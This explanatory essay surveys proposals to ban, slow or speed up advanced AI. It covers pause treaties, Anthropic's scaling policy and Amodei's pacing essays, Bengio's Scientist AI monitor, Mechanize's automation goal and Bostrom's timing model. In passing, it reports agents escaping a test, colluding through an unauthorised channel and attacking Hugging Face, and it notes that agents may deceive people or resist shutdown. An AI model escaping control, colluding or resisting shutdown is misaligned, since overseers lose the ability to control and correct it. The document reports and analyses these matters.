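Aguirre cites Anton Korinek's modelling, in which automation first raises wages and then makes them collapse. He wants to stop automating while wages are still high. In the earlier example of a product that takes ten tasks to make, society would let machines do nine and keep the tenth for people. It is hard to know when to stop, because wages could collapse even before that point.

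His plan would not save most existing jobs either. He expects Tool AI to displace huge numbers of workers over years, and thinks governments will probably need to provide a universal basic income or a share in assets. He also wants society to value and reward work that depends on people and is harder to automate.

### Displaced workers as allies

In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), philosophers at the University of Oslo, propose using job losses to bring about a ban. They start from an argument by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne that safety work may backfire by preventing the accidents that would frighten people into banning dangerous AI. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that accidents would lead to a ban. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fault they can fix, a very large one might come too late, and a dangerous AI might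 behave well until it was too powerful to stop.

Unemployment is harder to dismiss, and it would affect millions of people who have never thought about misaligned AI. Trade unions could organise them across borders, and small business owners might join. But jobs would have to disappear quickly. If they disappeared slowly, some workers would find new ones, governments would placate others with small concessions, and many might blame themselves for failing to retrain.

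Sterri and Skjelbred therefore conclude that, in the short run, people who want a ban might have reason to support faster automation and to oppose measures that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on AI and a universal basic income. They write, "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion."

They admit that this is ethically dubious, but think it is more acceptable than letting accidents happen, because society already allows firms to replace workers with machines. They also think it could raise the risk of catastrophe. Mass unemployment might bring authoritarians to power, make war more likely, or leave more skilled people angry and willing to misuse AI. But they argue that slowing automation would be hard before workers felt threatened, and might also be dangerous. Investors could keep funding research while governments restricted the use of AI, and when the restrictions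 ended, much more powerful systems would enter the economy all at once.

Unions would also be unlikely to trust campaigners who had done nothing to protect jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore imagine some safety advocates speeding up automation while others build the alliance with labour. The plan would defeat its own purpose if it became public, and they leave open whether it could be kept secret, which is harder now that they have published it in a journal.

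A more serious problem is that a workers' revolt could come too late if AI research is automated well before most other work. Sterri and Skjelbred expect people to lose their jobs before AI becomes an existential danger, because investors will stop paying for better models unless earlier ones earn money. But AI companies have made enormous sales without mass unemployment, and AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic when METR visited.

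An alliance with workers might also break up over when to end the ban. Proof that superintelligence was safe would satisfy a safety researcher, but a translator who wanted to keep her job would still have reason to support the ban. Sterri and Skjelbred hope that unions would let alignment research continue until society could lift the ban without mass unemployment, though they recognise that unions might want to ban that research too.

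This proposal comes from two philosophers and is not evidence that safety organisations want workers to suffer. The other plans described here would stop or slow AI development directly.

### Hopes for the long run

Yudkowsky and Soares don't want the ban to last forever. On the book's website, in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they guess that keeping humanity permanently at its present level would require draconian control over what people think and do. Even if it didn't, they would consider it a poor choice, because they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish. Elsewhere on the site, they say that an 80-year delay "might well be enough".

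Aguirre also leaves the decision to later generations. He writes that humanity may one day build an AGI it can really control, or decide that machines would run the world better than people do. He wants people to make that choice together, after a global discussion and with a much better scientific understanding of AI.

Some of the Statement's signatories sound less interested in ever building superintelligence. The actor Stephen Fry called it "a frontier too far", and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called it immoral and completely unnecessary. Yoshua Bengio, by contrast, spoke of what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence". People with very different hopes for 2100 could sign the same sentence because signing it commits them only to the view that nobody should build superintelligence yet.

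### Rival states and enforcement

BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, said the 2023 letter was unrealistic and helped bad actors, according to Fortune (2023). Scher and colleagues agree that a country gains little by stopping alone. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped. If both stopped, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition, pressure countries that stay out and, if necessary, disrupt any attempt to build superintelligence.

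Yudkowsky and Soares think governments would keep to a ban once they understood the danger. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, also on the book's website, they note that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons against its enemies, because nobody wins a nuclear war. They think building superintelligence would likewise be suicidal. If a government tried to build it anyway, Yudkowsky and Soares would accept military force as a last resort, and they cite America's 2025 strike on Iran as a precedent.

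This reply depends on leaders being almost certain that superintelligence would kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless government might take the gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. But Scher and colleagues try to persuade governments by appealing to a risk of only 10%. That may persuade a cautious government to sign a treaty, but it might not stop a reckless one from cheating.

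Nuclear weapons are also an imperfect precedent, because the world has avoided nuclear war even though nine countries have them. If the book is right, even one superintelligence would be a disaster, so a ban would have to stop everyone from building it.

The best argument that governments could enforce a ban is that training advanced AI takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines needed to etch them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips. Aguirre suggests that chips could report their own location. For example, if a chip answers a coded message within a thousandth of a second, it must be less than 150 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

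Scher and colleagues don't think remote checks are reliable enough yet. They want intelligence agencies to find existing chips and inspectors to have continuing access to them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored building.

They admit that governments could abuse such powers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. That comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it, but if superintelligence is decades away, the ban would give governments the new powers long before it prevented anything.

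The plan also gets harder to carry out the longer governments wait. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that once AI could do much of the work of AI research, a treaty would have to control how people ran existing models as well as how they trained new ones. METR's findings suggest that a treaty signed now might already need to be more intrusive than the one Scher and colleagues drafted.

They concede that there is no political will for a treaty, and propose starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information. MIRI's public message is much less gradual. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten's review of the book, MIRI thinks that the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might turn against AI if somebody put the case bluntly.

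### The cost of waiting

A long ban could also lead to deaths, if superintelligence would have cured diseases. About 60 million people die each year. On the assumption least favourable to a ban, superintelligence that went well would end all deaths on the day it arrived, so each year of delay would mean 60 million more deaths. A 10% chance of killing all eight billion people alive would mean 800 million deaths on average, about as many as occur in 13 years. Someone who cared only about people alive today should therefore accept a delay of up to 13 years if it removed the whole risk. At a 50% risk, they should accept up to 67 years.

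So a 10% risk alone may not justify a ban that lasts for decades. The risk would justify such a ban if superintelligence would save far fewer lives than this, or if the lives of future generations also count, since extinction would prevent them all. If a ban removed only part of the risk, the justified wait would be shorter. Scher and colleagues say that even a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they want governments to prepare for a long one because nobody knows how hard alignment will be.

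Aguirre accepts that people would wait longer for cures and calls this "a real cost". He argues that almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits later, whereas a fatal mistake would be permanent. This is no comfort to someone who is dying now, but he doesn't think medical research would have to stop. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about 100,000 times less computation than GPT-4, which is far below any of the proposed limits. Aguirre also quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought that models no bigger than GPT-4 could power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth.

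## The view that advanced AI should be built slowly and under conditions

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for companies to improve their models more slowly while outsiders check that safety work keeps up. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he doesn't want governments to ban it. He writes that his father died of a disease a few years before medicine could cure it, which is partly why he went into AI.

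Many safety researchers at AI companies hold some version of this view. Amodei would let developers continue, but only as fast as they could make each new model safe. A ban would instead stop them until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe.

### Careful developers at the front

People who build AI despite fearing it usually say that others would build it if they didn't. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies would continue building it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the danger depends heavily on how developers train, test and guard their models. A careful company could therefore reduce the risk even if it couldn't end the competition.

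Anthropic could do so partly through its own models and partly by changing what its rivals do, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Rivals can copy the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they also compete with it for staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), he said he hoped Anthropic's growing size would help it influence the industry.

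Safety staff often reason about their own jobs in the same way. A researcher may doubt that her employer should be building AGI, but if she resigns, somebody less worried may replace her. She also has some power over the company because she can take her skills elsewhere. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, said publicly that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic.

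The argument for a careful company joining the race fails if its entry makes every company hurry too much. Suppose that whoever builds superintelligence first has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if they are careless and a 10% chance if they are careful. With only careless companies in the race, the risk is 20%. If a careful company joins and has a one in three chance of finishing first, the risk falls to about 17%. But if the extra competition makes all the companies skimp on testing, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 25% for a careless company and 13% for a careful one, the overall risk becomes 21%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

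Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate, so getting rivals to match them does little to make up for speeding those rivals towards superintelligence. He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company can set a good example from second place.

### A promise to pause

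In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also said it generally didn't publish its capabilities research, because it didn't want to speed up progress.

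In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models into AI Safety Levels. These are based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and each higher level requires stronger protections. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training more powerful models if its models improved faster than its protections.

Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, describes how the policy worked in practice. A model reached level 3 if it could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use a biological weapon. In February 2025 safety staff worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might do this, while Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at over $61 billion. He told them to take the time they needed. They tested the model for almost a week, found it less capable than they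 had feared, and released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision painful because of the competition, and a pause of several months would have hurt much more.

Anthropic withdrew the promise a year later in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

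The change fits the argument for careful developers, since a company that stops alone gives up its influence. But that was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The new wording also releases Anthropic from the promise when rivals are close behind, which is when it would be most tempted to take less care over safety.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, had argued that people should expect companies to revise such commitments. He joined Anthropic soon afterwards. He likened the commitments to the rough first version of a product, which a company releases to find its faults, and wanted critics to ask how often companies update them and whether they settle the open questions. This is a good defence of changing the technical thresholds, because nobody in 2023 knew where to set them, but a weaker one of dropping a promise to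 stop, which is only useful if the company keeps it when stopping becomes expensive.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then become too fast for anyone to control the results, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The letter doesn't name the tools, but inspections of computer chips, like those in MIRI's draft treaty, would be one example.

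The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*) thinks this helped it attract support, because people could sign whether or not they thought it was time to slow down. Fortune (2026) called the language careful and slightly vague.

Safety staff signed alongside people who lead the development of new models. The signatories included Amodei, several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. The list later grew to 1,324 names, according to the programmer Simon Willison, and included Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who left to start Safe Superintelligence.

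A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that METR found about 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack. Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both responded that the world might need to slow AI development.

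Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. An agreement not to race then needs penalties. But if each company would prefer to slow down as long as the others did, the companies mainly need a reliable way to check on one another. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he wanted companies to start designing such arrangements before the government got involved.

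### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* that September. He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He now favoured slowing down because AI was speeding up AI research and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how a group of AI systems could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if developers used them for alignment research.

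He proposed three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where competition law was an obstacle. Third, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

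Anthropic took the first step without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

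In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Because he had expected politicians to be slow, in September he urged companies to set voluntary standards while they waited for laws, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

By 30 November, when he published his second essay, Amodei was asking for strong laws. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists his main proposals. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. They would also set levels of ability that developers could not pass until their safety measures had improved to match, though he gave no figures. After building a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before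 using it to help build the next one, except for safety work.

Anthropic adopted a waiting period of only 14 days, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. If each new model took 120 days to build with the help of the last one, and the company did nothing while it waited, a 14-day wait would lengthen each generation by 12% and a 75-day wait by 63%. The real delays would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the older model.

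The company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic could therefore drop them, as it dropped its promise to pause. It also listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November, and its new shareholders may object to delays. Amodei says that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

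Pachocki made a different proposal on 22 November, and Altman backed it. According to bdnews24's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will pass until they can understand and monitor AI better. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. The proposal was only an essay, and no other company had agreed to it.

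Perplexity would be a poor limit by itself, because it doesn't measure improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models. Pachocki accepts that developers would need other measures as well.

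By December, companies had thus done more than the letter required of them, while governments had done less than its signatories hoped. The United States had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it does not control the pace of AI. The companies' own efforts were also limited. Mowshowitz says evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised. Both companies also kept releasing frontier models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian site Actualno.

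Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes powerful AI can be built safely or how he would find out that he was wrong. He also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included China and everyone else. If so, Amodei disagrees with supporters of a ban mostly about whether governments could enforce one; if not, he also disagrees about whether a ban would be good.

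### AI that answers questions but does not act

Yoshua Bengio wants to change what developers build as well as how fast they build it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that the greatest danger comes from AI agents, because a system that pursues goals may learn to deceive people or resist being switched off. They propose a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world without trying to change it.

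The system would have two parts. One would form theories to explain what it observes, and the other would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. If asked whether a new drug would damage the liver, it might give a probability of 12%. It would not order a trial or have any preference about the result.

The Scientist AI could also act as a guard on AI agents. Before an agent took an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and a program would block the action if that chance was too high. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

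Someone could still turn such a system into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next step towards a goal and carrying out that step, so the proposal also needs rules about who may use the system and how. The system would probably preserve more jobs than agents would, because a firm would still need people to act on its answers. This also gives companies a strong commercial reason to build agents instead.

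### Life after work

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described the future he hopes for. He later called the essay an attempt to set out a dream, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. In the earlier essay, he also forecast that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years.

In his 2024 essay, Amodei expected that comparative advantage would let people keep finding useful things to do for a while, but thought AI would eventually become so capable and so cheap that the present economy would no longer make sense. He suspected that a large universal basic income would be only a small part of the solution. He also raised the possibility of an economy of AI systems that would give people resources for whatever the systems judged worth rewarding, based ultimately on human values. He did not say who would choose this arrangement or how people could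 change it. He was less worried about whether people would find meaning, because they already enjoy things that others do better, such as cycling up a mountain.

*The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published on 26 January 2026, is mostly about the dangers of AI. According to the financial site Longport, he repeated his warning about entry-level office jobs and forecast that AI might make the economy grow by 10–20% a year. The economy would then be 2.6 to 6.2 times as large after a decade, compared with 1.3 times at the 2.5% a year that the median economist in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected.

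He proposed higher taxes on the rich and more philanthropy, and said that he and Anthropic's other founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He also suggested that companies might keep paying employees long after their work had lost its economic value, which would help people who already worked at rich companies but not school-leavers looking for a first job. He recognised that democracy depends partly on the economy's need for ordinary people, a concern also behind gradual disempowerment. His remedies would mostly give money to people who had lost the power that came from being needed, and would do less to replace that power.

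"Entirely automating everything is not the future we want," OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki wrote in 2026, according to The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki warn*. They expect people to set directions, make trade-offs and supply judgement, taste and care, and they think these roles will become more important as AI improves. That forecast will prove wrong if AI comes to do these things better and more cheaply too.

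In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what life would be like if these plans succeeded. He imagines a world that has solved its practical and political problems, and asks what people would live for once machines could do everything better. He treats losing paid work as the easier problem, because people could still raise children, exercise and learn languages. But much of their leisure would also lose its point if a pill kept them fit, a machine could put Portuguese directly into their brains and robots were better at looking after their children.

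Bostrom thinks life could still be very good. People could feel intense pleasure, contemplate beautiful things and do activities for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to get the ball into the hole with a club instead of carrying it there. Some existing purposes would also remain, because they require a particular person. For example, a woman who wants her brother to cut her hair before her wedding, as he always has, wouldn't accept a robot instead, even if it did a better job.

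In *Deep Utopia*, which is neither a forecast nor a plan, Bostrom considers an economy in which people live on income from capital and land. That income would support only people who owned capital or land, or who received a share from others. He deliberately assumes that people have already solved the political problems, so the book doesn't explain who would hold power or how everyone else could trust them.

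*Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, is about what humanity should do if it survives. The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote most of the series, argues that survivors could easily end up with a future far worse than the best one they could achieve. They might commit one serious moral mistake, as earlier societies did when they accepted slavery, and then make it permanent.

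How much humanity achieves if it survives could matter more than whether it survives. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it does, will achieve 10% of what it could. The future is then worth 8% of its potential on average. Removing every risk to survival would raise this to 10%, whereas ensuring that humanity achieves its full potential if it survives would raise it to 80%. The result depends on the 10% figure, which is a guess at something nobody knows how to measure. If survivors achieved 90% of what they could, removing the risks to survival would be the better choice.

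MacAskill wants to stop any small group from using AI to take political power. Paid work is a minor part of his argument. A future without jobs could be excellent by his standards, but he doesn't say how people would receive an income during the transition.

### Sharing the gains

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues for the Future of Humanity Institute, deals with income more directly. Companies would promise to give away part of their profits if AI made those profits enormous relative to world output. The promise would cost little at first, because most companies will never become that rich. A company might therefore sign it for its reputation, but would probably refuse once it was already making the money.

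Sharing a company's profits worldwide would give each person less than the totals suggest. Suppose a company pledged to give away 1% of any profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. World output is roughly $110 trillion a year. If the company's profits reached 2% of that, or $2.2 trillion, it would give away about $230 billion, which is less than $30 for each person on Earth. If they reached 20%, each person would get a little over $900 a year. That would change the lives of the world's poorest people, but would not replace a barber's wages in a rich country. The payments would be enough to live on only if world output also grew many times over.

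O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this but did not predict that companies would adopt it. Enforcement would also be hard, because a company earning a fifth of the world's income might be more powerful than the governments whose courts had to hold it to its promise.

OpenAI has changed such a promise. In 2019 the company limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to its nonprofit parent. It removed the limits on returns in October 2025, when it gave investors ordinary shares and the nonprofit a stake of about 26%. The nonprofit may still do well from its shares.

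## The view that all labour should be automated soon

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil want paid work to end as soon as possible, whereas plans for sharing AI's profits mostly treat its end as a loss to make up for. In April 2025 they launched Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up. In their launch statement, *Mechanize, Inc* (2025), they said its purpose was to enable "the full automation of the economy". They put the market at about $60 trillion a year, which is what all the world's workers earn.

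Mechanize builds simulated workplaces for training other companies' AI models, and makes no robots or models of its own. A model might have to add a feature to an unfamiliar program or find out why the program crashes. Software marks the result, and the model's developer uses the marks to train the model. The founders started with software engineering but hope to cover everything people do in their jobs, including working with colleagues and changing plans when something goes wrong.

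Mechanize's founders don't expect to automate all labour quickly. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040, and *AI startup Mechanize aims to replace all professional roles*, an unsigned summary of an interview in the New York Times, gives the founders' range as 10 to 30 years. They would like it to happen sooner than they forecast, whereas many safety researchers would prefer a later date than the one they expect.

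### Income without wages

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that wages will collapse, perhaps below subsistence. They still expect most people to be far better off, because people can also live on investments, rent and government payments, and an economy with trillions of AI workers would have much more to pay out.

Barnett and colleagues use the decline of child labour as their historical example. Farming families once needed their children to work from as young as five. Machines made the families richer, parents sent their children to school instead, and governments outlawed most child labour. Barnett and colleagues expect adults to stop working in much the same way. But adults who lost their wages would need someone to support them, as parents supported those children.

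The founders expect governments to support people financially as labour is automated. Rich countries spent less than 10% of national income on pensions, health care and other social programmes in the early twentieth century, and now spend 15% to 35%. Barnett and colleagues calculate that if output rose tenfold, which they call "very conservative", and tax revenue rose in proportion, the United States could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

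They don't say when this would happen. At the 2.5% annual growth that the median economist in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected, output would take about 93 years to grow tenfold, and at 10% it would take 24. Tax revenue might not keep pace with output, because most American federal revenue comes from taxes on wages. Congress would have to tax capital far more heavily, against the wishes of its owners.

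Barnett and colleagues doubt that rich people could prevent wealth from being shared. If the rich controlled politics, they argue, they would have abolished progressive income tax and most welfare spending long ago. Leicht treats Mechanize as a prominent example of the belief that people will share wealth once there is enough of it. The evidence for this belief comes from a time when governments and employers needed people's work, so it doesn't show what they would do once they no longer needed it. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller agrees with Mechanize's founders that technology is hard to steer, but doubts that rulers would look after people they no longer needed.

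Faster automation makes this problem worse. A translator's pay can collapse within months of a machine becoming able to do her job, but a legislature has to pass new taxes and payments before they can take effect. Workers can bargain for those payments most easily while they can still strike, and faster automation gives them less time to do so.

The founders also compare humanity's future to life in Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive generous benefits, including a minimum pension worth over $5,700 a month. People would be like the citizens, and AI systems like the migrants. However, Qatar's citizens are rich mainly because their state controls a great deal of natural gas. Someone who lived in a country with no AI companies and owned no shares in one would be more like a person born outside Qatar. Barnett and colleagues accept that people with almost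 no capital might starve. They think the risk is quite small for citizens of rich democracies, but most people live elsewhere.

### Whether anyone can steer technology

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that full automation will come whether or not people want it. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which people can delay with barriers but not stop.

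Their evidence is that inventors who have never heard of one another often make the same discovery at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately found the same way to smelt aluminium. Isolated societies have also developed similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, currency and cities laid out on grids, as the Spanish did.

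Some countries have restricted technologies successfully, and the founders try to explain why AI is different. Nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do the same job at a similar cost, but nothing can replace nuclear weapons, so several countries built them. Human cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage, while AI that replaced workers would bring a large one quickly. The founders also think that AI tools which only assist people will be outcompeted by AI that replaces them. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a company could build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms at once.

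These examples are better evidence that technologies arrive eventually than that people can't delay them. In 1519 the Aztecs still had no iron tools, which Europeans had been making for over two thousand years. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, eighty years after the first was built. Barnett and colleagues say that delay may be possible, and few safety researchers want to give up advanced AI forever. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept most of the essay and still want to postpone superintelligence for eighty years.

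If full automation is inevitable, Mechanize can also take credit only for making it happen sooner. That could still do a lot of good if each month of delay means millions more deaths, but the founders don't calculate how much.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects the idea that nobody can steer technology and argues for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Jan Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment, objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that the founders ignore the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. He says humanity coordinates badly now, but could choose which technologies to build if it learned to act deliberately. He also calls the founders' essay an example of the thinking "you get when smart people do evil things".

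### From Epoch AI to Google

The founders had all worked at Epoch AI, which Besiroglu co-founded in 2022 to study what drives AI progress and to forecast its effects. Safety researchers rely heavily on Epoch's figures, so the three were close to the field and worked on one of its main questions. But forecasting AI differs from trying to prevent a catastrophe, and the launch statement and the two essays don't mention the risk that AI could kill people or escape human control. It would be fair to call the founders former colleagues of many safety researchers, but misleading to quote them as safety researchers who want to automate every job.

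Some people in AI safety took the launch as a betrayal. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, told Besiroglu, "You are a traitor", according to Fortune. Others questioned Epoch AI's integrity.

The founders told the New York Times that they wanted to automate white-collar jobs "as fast as possible". The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'* suggests that they said this partly to get attention.

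Mechanize's products have been much narrower than its goal. 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by Business Insider, says the company raised $9.1 million in April 2026 at a valuation of $500 million. In May, Mechanize released a test that gives an AI agent 24 hours to write a program from scratch that imitates the Game Boy Advance handheld games console.

By August Google was discussing a deal worth about $1.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). Google would hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology, which Mechanize would still own and could license to others. On 12 September another Chinese report, IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), said that Google had completed the hiring deal. Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind in August, according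 to his LinkedIn profile. The company also employs many safety researchers.

### Bostrom's argument about timing

Nick Bostrom, whose *Deep Utopia* imagines life after work, makes a more careful case for speed that allows for the chance that AI kills everyone. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks when superintelligence should arrive on a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because someone who doesn't play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day without superintelligence.

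He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligent medicine gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about another 1,400 years on average. A 3% chance of 1,400 more years is an expected 42 years, so launching would raise life expectancy unless it had more than about a 97% chance of killing everyone.

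Bostrom does not recommend taking a risk that large. He points out that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Most of the paper is about how long to wait, since safety work could lower the risk but people will die in the meantime.

Suppose launching today has a 20% chance of killing all eight billion people, and a year of safety work would cut this to 18%. The result then depends on how many people die during the year.

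| | Launch now | Wait a year, 2.5% die | Wait a year, 0.8% die |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive at launch | 8 billion | 7.8 billion | 7.94 billion |
| Chance that AI kills everyone | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| Average number of survivors | 6.4 billion | 6.4 billion | 6.51 billion |

Bostrom's model uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, which follows from assuming that people have 40 years left on average and the same chance of dying every year. At that rate, the deaths during the wait cancel out the benefit of the extra safety work. But 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. The actual rate is lower than 2.5% because most people are too young to be likely to die soon. At the lower rate, launching a year early would cause about 110 million more deaths on average.

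Bostrom also derives a formula for the best wait in years:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)]

Here *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m* and *n* are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once. The waits below assume that the risk falls by a tenth each year.

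| Risk of launching today | Best wait if 2.5% die each year | Best wait if 0.8% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 25% | 3 years | 13 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years |

The longest waits in the last column are somewhat too long, because today's population will age and die at a higher rate.

The choice of risk estimate matters even more. In the surveys, the median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was usually 5% among AI researchers and 25% among the Summit's respondents. Neither group was estimating the risk of launching superintelligence today, which would probably be higher. But if their estimates were roughly right for a launch today, the same formula would imply launching immediately at 5% and waiting for years at 25%.

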